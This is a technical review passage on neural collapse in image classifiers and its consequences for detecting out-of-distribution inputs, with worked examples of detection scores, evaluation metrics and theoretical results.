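# Neural collapse and its consequences for detecting novel inputs

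## Neural collapse and the detection of novel inputs

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears in neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. Such a network computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each input before it outputs an answer. Late in training, the vectors for all the training examples of a class move toward a single point, and the points for different classes become equally distant from one another. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained several hundred image classifiers, and described and named the pattern in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

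Neural collapse matters for detecting novel inputs, which are inputs unlike a network's training data, because many detection methods use the same vectors that collapse. Some researchers hold that collapse makes novel inputs easier to recognise, while others hold that it destroys the information a detector needs.

### From image to probabilities

A classifier receives an image as numbers, the colour intensities of its pixels. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, cat, ship and so on). Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The classifier is a neural network that passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer performs a simple calculation with constants, called weights, that are learned in training. The vector that enters the last layer is called the feature,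 h. It has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a common network design.

The last layer is linear. It holds one weight vector w_c and one constant b_c for each class c, and from these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

f_c = w_c · h + b_c

A class gets a high logit when the feature is long and points the same way as that class's weight vector. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

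p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts the first class. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the training examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class.

The network's probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so it cannot output "none of these". A CIFAR-10 classifier given a photograph of a house number still divides 100% of the probability among airplane, cat, ship and the other seven classes, and it may assign nearly all of it to one of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the probability of the top class averaged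 91%.

Misplaced confidence is harmful when a wrong answer is worse than a request for help. Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a diagnostic model, which should flag difficult cases for a human. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a different scanner can put medical images outside the training distribution. Systems that take actions also need to detect novel inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) considers irreparable errors, such as a car crash. An agent cannot learn to avoid these by trial and error, so it should ask a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. It has to recognise such situations accurately, or it will ask too often. *When to ASK* (2026) adds that an agent can start a task in a familiar state and gradually drift into states that its training never covered.

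Most research on neural collapse and detection concerns the simpler case of still images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) is a benchmark that compares nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet-1K, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes. It defines the task as identifying images that belong to none of the classifier's known categories. Papers call data from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and novel inputs, which come from elsewhere, out-of-distribution (OOD). A novel input is near if it resembles the known classes, as a fox resembles a dog, and far if it plainly differs from them, as a house number differs from animals and vehicles. Near inputs are usually harder to detect, and the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), already noted a shift of attention toward them.

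### The four properties of neural collapse

The class mean μ_c is the average feature of the training examples of class c, and μ_G is the average feature of all training examples. Papyan and colleagues use four properties, known as NC1 to NC4, to describe the state that training tends toward.

In variability collapse (NC1), the features of each class converge to their class mean, so a photograph of a sleeping cat and one of a running cat end up with almost the same feature.

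In convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex ETF (NC2), the class means, measured from μ_G, approach equal length, and the angle between each pair approaches the widest that C vectors can all keep from one another. The cosine of that angle is −1/(C−1). It cannot be lower because the squared length of the sum of C unit vectors with the same pairwise cosine a is C + C(C−1)a, which cannot be negative. Two classes therefore sit opposite each other, three at 120 degrees in a plane, and four at the corners of a tetrahedron. With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, and with a thousand it is barely more than 90. The arrangement needs C−1 dimensions, which some networks lack. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, note that the features of ViT-B, a widely used image network, have 768 entries, too few for a full simplex ETF over ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

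Self-duality (NC3) means that each class's weight vector in the last layer is proportional to that class's mean, measured from μ_G, with the same scale factor for every class.

The nearest-class-mean rule (NC4) means that the network assigns each input to the class whose mean lies closest to its feature. With μ_G as the origin, the squared distance from a feature h to a class mean μ_c is ‖h‖² − 2 h·μ_c + ‖μ_c‖². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last once the means have equal length. The nearest mean is then the one with the largest product h·μ_c, which the aligned weight vectors compute. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the features satisfy NC1 and NC2 exactly and the last layer minimizes a squared-error loss, then NC3 and NC4 follow.

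### Measuring collapse

The usual measure of variability collapse shares the name NC1:

NC1 = Tr(S_W S_B⁺) / C

Here S_W is the within-class covariance, the average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ over the training examples, and S_B is the between-class covariance, the average of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ over the classes. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero and leaves the others at zero. Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The formula divides the scatter within classes by the separation between them, so a lower value means stronger collapse.

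If three class means of length one lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), they average to zero and S_B is half the identity matrix, so S_B⁺ is twice the identity. If each class also has covariance s² times the identity around its mean, then S_W S_B⁺ is 2s² times the identity, its trace is 4s², and NC1 = 4s²/3. For s = 0.1, NC1 is 0.013, and the classes are tight clusters with means about 1.7 apart. For s = 0.5, it is 0.33, and neighbouring classes overlap at their edges.

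For C classes in a simplex ETF, with the same scatter s in each of its C−1 directions, the same calculation gives NC1 = (C−1)²s²/C. With s = 0.1, this is 0.013 for three classes but 0.081 for ten, so values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. The pseudoinverse also makes NC1 ignore scatter in every direction in which the class means do not differ. In a 512-entry feature with ten classes, the means span nine directions. The other 503 form the residual subspace, where a network can still have plenty of variation even if its NC1 is very low.

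Papyan and colleagues measure each of the remaining properties separately, and all the measures reach zero at full collapse. For equal lengths, they divide the standard deviation of the class means' lengths by the average length. For equal angles, they average the absolute difference between each pairwise cosine and −1/(C−1). For self-duality, they rescale the matrix of weights and the matrix of class means to the same overall size, then compute the squared distance between them. For NC4, they compute the share of test images on which the network and the nearest-class-mean rule disagree.

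### When collapse appears

Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, for 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training data). Their terminal phase of training begins once the network classifies practically every training example correctly, which they set at 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. The loss is still above zero at that point, because the softmax probability of the correct class approaches one without reaching it, and further training keeps changing the features. Collapse continued well into this phase. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree, showing signs before the terminal phase and strengthening gradually during it, and Kim and Yoon add that perfect collapse is rare with finite data and ordinary training.

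Some training recipes hardly produce neural collapse at all. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks about 3,900 times, varying the optimizer (the rule that turns the loss into weight changes) and the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero). In one comparison on images of clothing, NC1 ended at 0.05 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and 0.04 with the optimizer Adam, but at 0.20 with AdamW, a variant of Adam that applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of through the gradient. Even 0.20 was 97% below that network's starting value. In practice all these measures level off above zero, so whether 0.20 counts as collapse depends on a cut-off that nobody has fixed.

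Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the size of the sum of the last layer's weight vectors instead, which must be zero if the weights form a simplex ETF. It fell to 0.0002 with SGD and rose to 5.33 with AdamW. This is better evidence than NC1 alone that the AdamW network was not approaching full collapse, so a finding about collapsed networks may not necessarily apply to a network trained another way.

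Neural collapse is also, strictly, a property of training examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured within-class variance separately on training and test images of the known classes. In many settings, the training features collapsed but the test features did not. They also point out that a network trained for less than one epoch, as is common with very large datasets scraped from the internet, will not show collapse on its training data because it never fits those data closely. The test features matter for detection because a detector has to distinguish novel inputs from new images of known classes, whose features are more spread out than the training clusters suggest.

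### Scores for telling known from novel

A detection score assigns each input a number, high for inputs that resemble known data, and the detector accepts inputs that score above a threshold. The basic scores below are post-hoc, meaning they apply to an already trained network.

The oldest baseline is the maximum softmax probability, max_c p_c, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. Its weakness is that a network's confidence on inputs far from the training data depends partly on chance differences between training runs. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on the same data and found that softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, could be low for one network and high for another on the same novel input. The entropy was reliably high only for ambiguous inputs, those that could belong to more than one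 known class.

The energy score keeps information that softmax discards:

log Σ_c exp(f_c)

The energy score here is strictly the negative of the energy. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so logits of (4, 1, 0) and (14, 11, 10) both give a top probability of 0.936, but their energy scores are 4.07 and 14.07. In a real example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number received nearly equal top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

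Other scores bypass the logits and use the feature itself. The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, in units of the scatter within classes:

−min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ S_W⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

In the three-class example, a feature that lies 0.5 from its nearest class mean has a squared distance of 25 when s = 0.1 and of 1 when s = 0.5. The same displacement is glaring in one network and ordinary in the other. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score in a more elaborate form, which combined distances from several layers and added a small perturbation to the input. Mukhoti and colleagues instead use a Gaussian-mixture feature density. They fit a separate bell-shaped distribution to each class, with its own mean and covariance S_c, and take the logarithm of the weighted sum, where π_c is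 the share of class c in the training data:

log Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, S_c)

Both scores assume that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test of that assumption, and proposed a score that does without it:

−‖z − z_k‖, with z = h/‖h‖

Here z_k is the k-th closest training feature to z (Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10). They divide each feature by its length (L2 normalization), which leaves only its direction, and they consider this step essential to their results. Like every distance score, theirs relies on the features of novel inputs being far from those of known inputs.

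The feature length ‖h‖, which L2 normalization removes, can serve on its own as a score for detecting novel inputs, because an input that resembles no known class is expected to produce a shorter feature. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a detector for collapsed networks that combines such a length term with an angle.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers summarise how well a score works. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen novel one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs wrongly accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, so lower is better.

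Suppose a test has 20 known inputs, with one score of 2, one of 4 and eighteen of 8 or more, and five novel inputs with scores of 1, 3, 3.5, 5 and 6. The known input at 2 scores below four novel inputs and the one at 4 scores below two, so 94 of the 100 pairs of a known and a novel input are in the right order and AUROC is 0.94. To accept 95% of the known inputs, or 19 of 20, the threshold must be 4. The novel inputs at 5 and 6 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 40%. If the known input at 4 had scored 8, AUROC would have risen only to 0.96, but FPR95 would have dropped to zero, because FPR95 depends on the few known inputs with the lowest scores while AUROC averages over all of them.

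AUROC and FPR95 can therefore rank scores differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network on images of textures, the energy score had a better FPR95 than maximum softmax (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (0.852 against 0.885). Neither metric measures whether the confidence behind a score is sensible. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment with digits and noise, AUROC was a respectable 0.90 even though average confidence on noise was 91%, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence.

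The choice of novel data matters at least as much. Sun and colleagues compared the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores on a single CIFAR-10 network. On house numbers from the SVHN dataset, the Mahalanobis score did better, with an FPR95 of 9% against 28%. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, it misclassified 84% of the novel images as known, against 48% for the nearest-neighbour score. Distance from the known classes also matters. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues' density score had an average AUROC of 0.979 for house numbers and 0.913 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training data.

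### Neural collapse and feature collapse

Feature collapse is different from neural collapse. It happens when a network maps novel inputs onto the features of known ones, or so close to them that no score computed from the features can distinguish them. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a toy problem of two classes in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point from well outside both classes landed on top of class data.

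They then tested image classifiers with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the novel inputs. On top of the features sat a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. One such classifier had an accuracy of 93.6% and an AUROC of 0.498, no better than a coin toss, so high accuracy gave no warning that detection had failed. The remedy was to make the network roughly preserve distances:

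K_L d(x, x′) ≤ d(h, h′) ≤ K_U d(x, x′)

Here x and x′ are any two inputs, h and h′ their features, d a distance, and K_L and K_U positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. With this constraint, AUROC rose to 0.959. Some of that gain may have come from the architecture, which also differed between the constrained and unconstrained networks. A second method improved by less, from 0.876 to 0.958.

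Neural collapse, by contrast, describes only known data. Computing NC1 requires no novel inputs, and the result does not show where the network would map them. A network might pack each known class into a tight cluster and map house numbers to the empty space between clusters, or it might pack the classes just as tightly and map house numbers onto those clusters. Feature collapse can also occur while the known classes are still loosely scattered. The two ideas are related in one respect, which is that complete variability collapse violates the lower bound above for any two different training images of the same class, because it gives them identical features. How far this merging extends to images outside the training set is an open question.

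Neural collapse could either help or hinder the detection of novel inputs. It could help because tight clusters at the corners of a simplex fill almost none of the feature space, which leaves room for an input that belongs to no class to stand out. Ben Ammar and colleagues designed a detector on this basis. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports better detection in networks that collapse sooner, though it warns that "more NC is not always better". Collapse could hinder detection because a network that maps every cat to one point has discarded pose, background and texture, and those details may show that an input is novel. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse causes simple novel images to go undetected, and Hui and colleagues found that features which had collapsed further could be less useful for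 new tasks. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) added a training penalty that pulls features toward their class centres and saw average AUROC fall from 0.9483 to 0.9366. The gap is small, and the detector's calibration used images from one of the novel datasets. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite the 2022 work on early collapse as evidence that collapse helps detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same work as evidence that collapse harms it.

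## What the mathematics says about lost information

The argument that neural collapse harms detection is based on inputs with identical features. A detection score is a function s of the feature h. If the network gives a novel input x′ and a known input x the same feature, it has removed the difference between them. Then s(h(x′)) = s(h(x)) for every s, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other.

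The argument extends to whole datasets. Suppose that a share q of the novel inputs have final features with the same distribution as those of known inputs. A score that uses only the final feature ranks these novel inputs against known ones no better than chance. At best it ranks all the other novel inputs correctly, so its AUROC cannot exceed 1 − q/2, which is 0.8 when q = 0.4. A score that also uses earlier layers, as the original Mahalanobis detector of 2018 did, may still distinguish the inputs that the final feature cannot.

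Hui and colleagues apply the same reasoning to known data. They imagine merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and training a network to tell the groups apart. If every image lands on one of two points, a classifier given only these points can get at most one class per group right, so its accuracy on the original ten classes is at most 20%. The argument holds only if images the network never trained on also land on these points.

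### Why collapse does not settle where novel inputs go

Neural collapse on the training set does not determine how a network treats new inputs. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) point out in *Heads collapse, features stay* that the definitions of neural collapse "apply exclusively to the training data". Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021) note in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* that infinitely many networks can produce the same collapsed features on one training set and still behave very differently on new data. Hui and colleagues add that a network could collapse perfectly on its training set and act as a random function on everything else.

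Real networks have somewhat less freedom, because they are continuous functions. An image that differs imperceptibly from a training image gets nearly the same feature. If a photograph of a cat fades gradually into one of a ship, the feature must change from the cat mean to the ship mean without a jump, so some of the images in between must have features that are not class means. But continuity puts very little constraint on the feature of a photograph of something new, far from every training image.

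An experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues shows that the training data alone do not determine where a network places novel inputs in its feature space. They trained several designs on the same handwritten digits, some of them deliberately ambiguous, and used images of clothing as novel inputs. The feature densities of digits and clothing overlapped in two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, but separated in a ResNet-18 whose layers had a limit on how far they could stretch their inputs. The comparison does not hold the degree of neural collapse fixed, so it cannot isolate the effect of collapse.

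### The unconstrained features model

Most proofs that collapse should occur use the unconstrained features model, a simplified model of training that Mixon, Parshall and Pi introduced in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020). A large network can fit almost any assignment of features to its training images, so the model drops the network and treats each training feature as a free variable. Training then means choosing the features and the last layer together.

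In the version that Zhu and colleagues study, there are C classes with n examples each. The model minimizes

(1/Cn) Σ_c Σ_i L(W h_{c,i} + b, c) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

Here h_{c,i} is the feature of example i of class c, H contains all these features, W and b are the weights and biases of the last layer, and L is the cross-entropy loss. The other terms are weight decay, with positive strengths λ_W, λ_H and λ_b.

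Each class collapses to a point because the best solution gives all its examples the same feature. For fixed W and b, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the feature, so replacing all n features of a class by their average cannot raise the loss. It also lowers the length penalty, unless the features were already identical.

The equal angles take more work. Zhu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the objective and find the conditions under which a solution reaches it. They prove that if a feature has at least C entries, every global minimum has

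h_{c,i} = √(λ_W / (λ_H n)) · w_c

for all i, with weight vectors that form a simplex ETF. If a feature has more than C entries, they also prove that there are no other local minima. Wherever else the gradient vanishes, some direction still leads downhill, so gradient descent from a random start will almost surely not get stuck.

Mixon and colleagues obtained a weaker result for squared-error loss without weight decay. There, only some of the global minima are collapsed, and collapse depends on initialising training close to zero. *On the Optimization Landscape of Neural Collapse under MSE Loss* (2022) analyses squared error with weight decay.

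The simplification describes training features fairly well. Zhu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay on the last layer and the features, as in the model, and another with ordinary weight decay on all weights. Both networks showed neural collapse, and their test accuracies were 77.9% and 78.4%, respectively. The theorems assume that the loss includes weight decay. AdamW applies weight decay separately, so it does not descend the theorems' objective. This is consistent with the weaker collapse that Zhao and colleagues found with AdamW.

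The model contains no inputs, so it cannot describe novel ones. The averaging step above moves each feature independently, whereas in a network every feature comes from an image through shared weights, and changing those weights also moves the features of other images. Mixon and colleagues acknowledge that their feature maps exist only on the training set and have "no hope of generalizing to a test set". One could add a variable for the feature of a novel image, but no loss term would involve it, so the length penalty alone would pull it to the origin, whatever the image showed. This pull would be an artefact of the model, since real training cannot penalize the feature of an image it never processes.

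Zhu and colleagues also tested whether collapse depends on the content of the images by giving the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that each "class" was an arbitrary mixture of cats, ships and trucks. Networks large enough to memorize the labels still collapsed, and their training features formed the usual simplex, even though a new photograph of a cat had no correct class. Collapse alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned what the members of a class have in common, which a detector would need to recognise a novel input.

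Later work, such as *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024), extends the proofs to networks that compute their features from inputs, but proofs of collapse still cover only the features of training data.

### Five places for a novel feature

A small example shows why it matters where the features of novel inputs lie. It has three classes in a three-dimensional feature space, with means at (1, 0, 0), (−1/2, 0.866, 0) and (−1/2, −0.866, 0). Each weight vector is five times its class mean, and the constants b_c are zero. The training features have collapsed completely. The means lie in the plane of the first two axes, called the class plane, and the third axis is the residual subspace.

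Suppose that the features of test images from known classes lie within 0.2 of their class mean. Their softmax confidence is then at least 0.995, their length is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the ratio of their projected length in the class plane to their full length is at least 0.98. A score detects a novel feature if the feature has lower confidence, a shorter length, a larger distance or a smaller ratio than every test image from a known class.

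| Novel feature | Softmax confidence | Length | Distance to nearest mean | Share in class plane | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 1 | nothing |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.333 | 0 | 1 | undefined | confidence, length, distance |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.333 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | confidence, distance, share |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.999 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | distance, share |
| (3, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 3 | 2 | 1 | distance |

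A novel input whose feature is (1, 0, 0) is a case of feature collapse. Its feature exactly equals a class mean, so no score computed from the feature can identify the input as novel.

The feature (1, 0, 1) has the same confidence for a different reason. Its logits are 5, −2.5 and −2.5, the same as those of (1, 0, 0), because every weight vector has a zero in its third entry. Ben Ammar and colleagues describe this as splitting a feature into a part that the weights act on and a part that they multiply to zero. The second part is lost only in the last layer, so it cannot affect softmax confidence or the energy score, but it remains in the feature for other scores to use.

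At (3, 0, 0), the logit of the first class is 15 instead of 5. Confidence rounds to 1 and the energy score also rises to 15, so by both measures this input looks more familiar than a typical known image. L2 normalization would make it even harder to detect, because it would move the feature to (1, 0, 0), which is exactly the class mean. It would move (1, 0, 1) to (0.71, 0, 0.71), which is still 0.77 from the nearest mean.

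A test that rejects unusually short features catches only the origin. One that also rejected unusually long features would catch (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 0) as well. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) argue in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* that cross-entropy training pushes features toward equal length, so length may carry little information in practice.

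Distance detects the novel input in every case except the one where no score can, but only because the example packs known features tightly in all three directions. All five rows have the same training features and perfect neural collapse, so whether a novel input is undetectable, easy to detect or detectable only by some scores depends entirely on where the network maps it.

### Theorems that assume a location

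Some theorems do cover novel inputs, but they need an assumption about where the features of those inputs lie. Kim and Yoon study the squared distances from a feature to all C class means and take their variance. A known feature is close to one mean and far from the others, so its variance is high. If the features have length one and the means form a simplex ETF of length R around the origin, expanding the squares gives

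variance = 4R² p² / (C − 1)

where p is the share of the feature's length in the span of the class means. In the three-class example with R = 1, the variance is 2p². It is 2 for (1, 0, 0), 1 for the normalized version of (1, 0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0, 1).

Kim and Yoon prove that every known input has a higher variance than a novel one if the absolute value of the novel feature's inner product with each class mean is less than R(R − ε)/√(C − 1), where ε is the largest distance between a known feature and its class mean. For R = 1 and ε = 0.2, this limit is 0.57. Of the five novel features, only (0, 0, 1) meets the condition. The normalized (1, 0, 1) has an inner product of 0.71 with the first class mean, which is above the limit, and the origin cannot be normalized because it has no direction.

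A further result drops this condition but assumes that known features lie entirely in the span of the class means. A novel feature then never has a higher variance than a known one, and the two are equal if the novel feature also lies in the span, as (3, 0, 0) does. Kim and Yoon call the assumption an idealized limit and test a weaker claim, that known features have a larger squared share in the span on average. This held in all 22 combinations of network and dataset they checked where features had at least as many entries as there were classes. That is good evidence about averages, but many individual novel inputs could still have a share as large as that of known ones.

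Lanzillotta and colleagues start from a stronger assumption. Their subject is continual learning, in which a network trains on one set of classes after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. They treat forgotten classes like classes the network has never seen, and define a class as novel if its average feature is orthogonal to the span of the current class means, measured from their overall mean. For a small learning rate η and weight decay λ, they derive

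m(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) · m_⊥(t₀)

where m(t) is the average feature of the novel class at training step t, t₀ is a step late in training, and m_⊥ is the part of the average outside the span. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the average halves about every 13,900 steps and so drifts toward the origin.

Gradient steps stop changing training features outside the span, and the derivation assumes the same for novel inputs. This is a strong assumption because the network uses the same weights for all inputs. The result also describes only an average. If the features of three novel inputs fall exactly on the three class means of the example, they average to the origin, which is orthogonal to every class mean, but none of the three inputs is detectable. Ben Ammar and colleagues' orthogonality theorem likewise concerns only the mean of the novel features. The variance in Lanzillotta and colleagues' formula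 does not shrink to zero. It contains a term that grows with the size of the known class means, so individual novel features can remain far from the origin.

### Spread relative to distance

Collapse makes clusters smaller, but shrinking alone does not destroy information. If every feature of both known and novel inputs is divided by ten, all distances fall by a factor of ten and all covariances by a factor of 100. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same because its square is a ratio of squared distance to covariance, and both fall by a factor of 100.

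A novel feature that lies 0.5 from the nearest class mean has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 25 when the within-class scatter is 0.1. Suppose further training reduces the scatter to 0.01. With the known clusters equally tight in every case, detection then depends on where the novel feature ends up. If it stays where it is, the squared distance rises to 2,500 and detection becomes much easier. If it moves ten times closer to the mean, the squared distance remains 25. If it moves a hundred times closer, the squared distance drops to 0.25 and the novel input looks like a typical member of the class.

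Lanzillotta and colleagues use a similar ratio for two whole classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂)

This quantity is a proven lower bound on the squared Mahalanobis distance between the classes. For a known and a novel class, the bound shows that separation also depends on the spread of the novel class, which a measure of neural collapse on known data does not include.

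A penalty that pulls known features toward their class centres may pull novel features in even faster, which could explain why Ray found that tightening clusters can harm detection. Ray's AUROC values are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it, since AUROC does not measure which features moved.

NC1 is a poor substitute for the relevant ratio because it does not depend on distances to novel features or on the residual subspace. In the three-class example, let the known features have a scatter of 0.1 in each direction of the class plane and r along the third axis. NC1 is 0.013 for every r, but the squared Mahalanobis distance of (1, 0, 1) is 1/r², which is 100 for r = 0.1 and 1 for r = 1. Two networks with the same NC1 can therefore differ in whether they detect this input.

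### When the covariance is nearly singular

Strong collapse also creates a numerical problem for the Mahalanobis distance. At full collapse the within-class covariance S_W is zero, so the inverse in the formula does not exist. Before that point, some directions already have almost no variance. If u_i are the perpendicular directions along which S_W acts as a simple scaling, and v_i are the variances in those directions, then

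squared distance = Σ_i (u_i · (h − μ_c))² / v_i

In a direction with a training variance of 10⁻⁸, a displacement of 0.001 adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, as much as a displacement of 1 in a direction with a variance of 0.01. The score then depends heavily on the least reliable numbers in the covariance, which sampling and rounding errors can easily change. Test images from known classes can also get large distances, because their features rarely match the training features to three decimal places.

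Even without collapse, a covariance matrix can lack an inverse if there are too few examples. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class. Once their mean is subtracted, 500 feature vectors span at most 499 dimensions, but a ResNet-18 feature vector has 512. A covariance matrix computed separately for each class, as in Mukhoti and colleagues' density, therefore has no inverse. Sharing one covariance matrix across all classes uses all 50,000 images, which avoids this problem but not the effect of collapse.

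The choice of repair for the singular covariance matrix can determine which novel inputs a detector catches. Suppose that the known features in the three-class example have a scatter of 0.1 in the class plane and none along the third axis. A pseudoinverse ignores the third axis, so it gives the feature (1, 0, 1) a distance of zero and the detector misses it. Adding 0.0001 to each variance before inverting gives the same feature a squared distance of 10,000, and the detector catches it. Adding a much larger constant makes the score nearly proportional to ordinary squared distance, so it no longer corrects for spread. Two studies that report a "Mahalanobis" score on a collapsed network may therefore get different results because they used different repairs, even if their networks learned the same features.

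### Collapse on training and test images

Hui and colleagues define three kinds of variability collapse to distinguish collapse on training images from collapse on test images. Each is defined for training that continues indefinitely on a finite training set.

- **Train collapse:** every training image converges to the point of its class.
- **Weak test collapse:** every new image from the same distribution converges to one of the class points, possibly the wrong one.
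- **Strong test collapse:** every new image converges to the point of its most probable class.

Strong test collapse is unrealistic because its definition requires collapse for training sets of every size. Even a network trained on ten images would have to classify all future images as well as the best possible classifier. Weak test collapse is possible in principle. Hui and colleagues construct an example by replacing a trained network's feature with a code for the class it predicts. Such a feature would severely harm detection, because every novel input would also land exactly on a class point and a score could use only the predicted class.

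Ordinary networks did not behave this way. Hui and colleagues tested ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets, and the spread of the test features never became negligible. Even the training features kept a noticeable spread in some settings. The researchers used no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), so the gap may be smaller in networks trained the usual way.

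The two kinds of spread can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became tighter and the training features looser. They stopped training at a fixed low loss, and they would expect the training spread to vanish for every training-set size if training continued indefinitely. Networks in practice are not trained that long, so a lower NC1 on the training set need not mean tighter clusters for a detector to use.

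Later work has kept the distinction between training data and new data. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) states that train collapse does not guarantee good performance on new data, and compares training and test results for three optimizers. Lanzillotta and colleagues distinguish statistics of the available training examples from those of the full population. In their continual-learning experiments, a network is trained again on a small stored sample of old images. These images collapse strongly, and their covariance misses many directions in which the full class varies.

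The gap causes false alarms if the covariance and the threshold both come from training features. Suppose features form a Gaussian cloud with equal spread in three directions, and the threshold accepts 95% of training images. If test features have twice the spread, the detector rejects about 58% of known test images instead of 5%. More directions make the problem worse because small excesses add up. With 512 directions, the detector rejects about 92% of known test images even if the test spread is only 10% larger than the training spread. Real features are not this regular, but the calculation shows how sensitive the threshold is to differences in spread.

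The usual remedy is to set the threshold using known images held out of training. This restores the intended 5% false alarm rate, but the detector misses more novel inputs. In the three-direction case with a training scatter of 0.1, the threshold on the squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 7.8 to 31. A novel feature 0.5 from the nearest class mean has a squared distance of 25, so the detector now accepts it as known, though it would have rejected it under the old threshold.

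AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the threshold the user chooses, so a detector can do well on both and still raise constant false alarms if the user sets the threshold using collapsed training features.

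## Experiments that strengthen collapse

The mathematics does not determine where a network places novel inputs, so only experiments can show how stronger collapse affects detection. The best-known attempt is *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023), the published version of the 2022 paper on early collapse that other researchers cite for opposite conclusions. Its experiments speed up collapse, track it alongside detection during training, and finally train networks on the collapse measures themselves.

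### Deep Deterministic Uncertainty as the baseline

Haas and colleagues modify Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method for which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed their Gaussian-mixture feature density. DDU also constrains the network during training to guard against feature collapse.

The constraint is spectral normalization, which rescales a layer's weight matrix W to keep its largest singular value under a limit. Multiplying by W stretches the difference between two inputs by at most that value, so a small change in the image cannot cause a large change in the feature. DDU pairs this with a residual network such as ResNet, whose blocks add a correction g(v) to their input v instead of replacing it. If g stretches differences by at most a factor k below one, two inputs a distance d apart leave the block between (1 − k)d and (1 + k)d apart, so the block cannot merge them. This guarantee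 weakens with depth, however. With k = 0.5, eight blocks in a row could shrink a distance to 0.4% of its original size.

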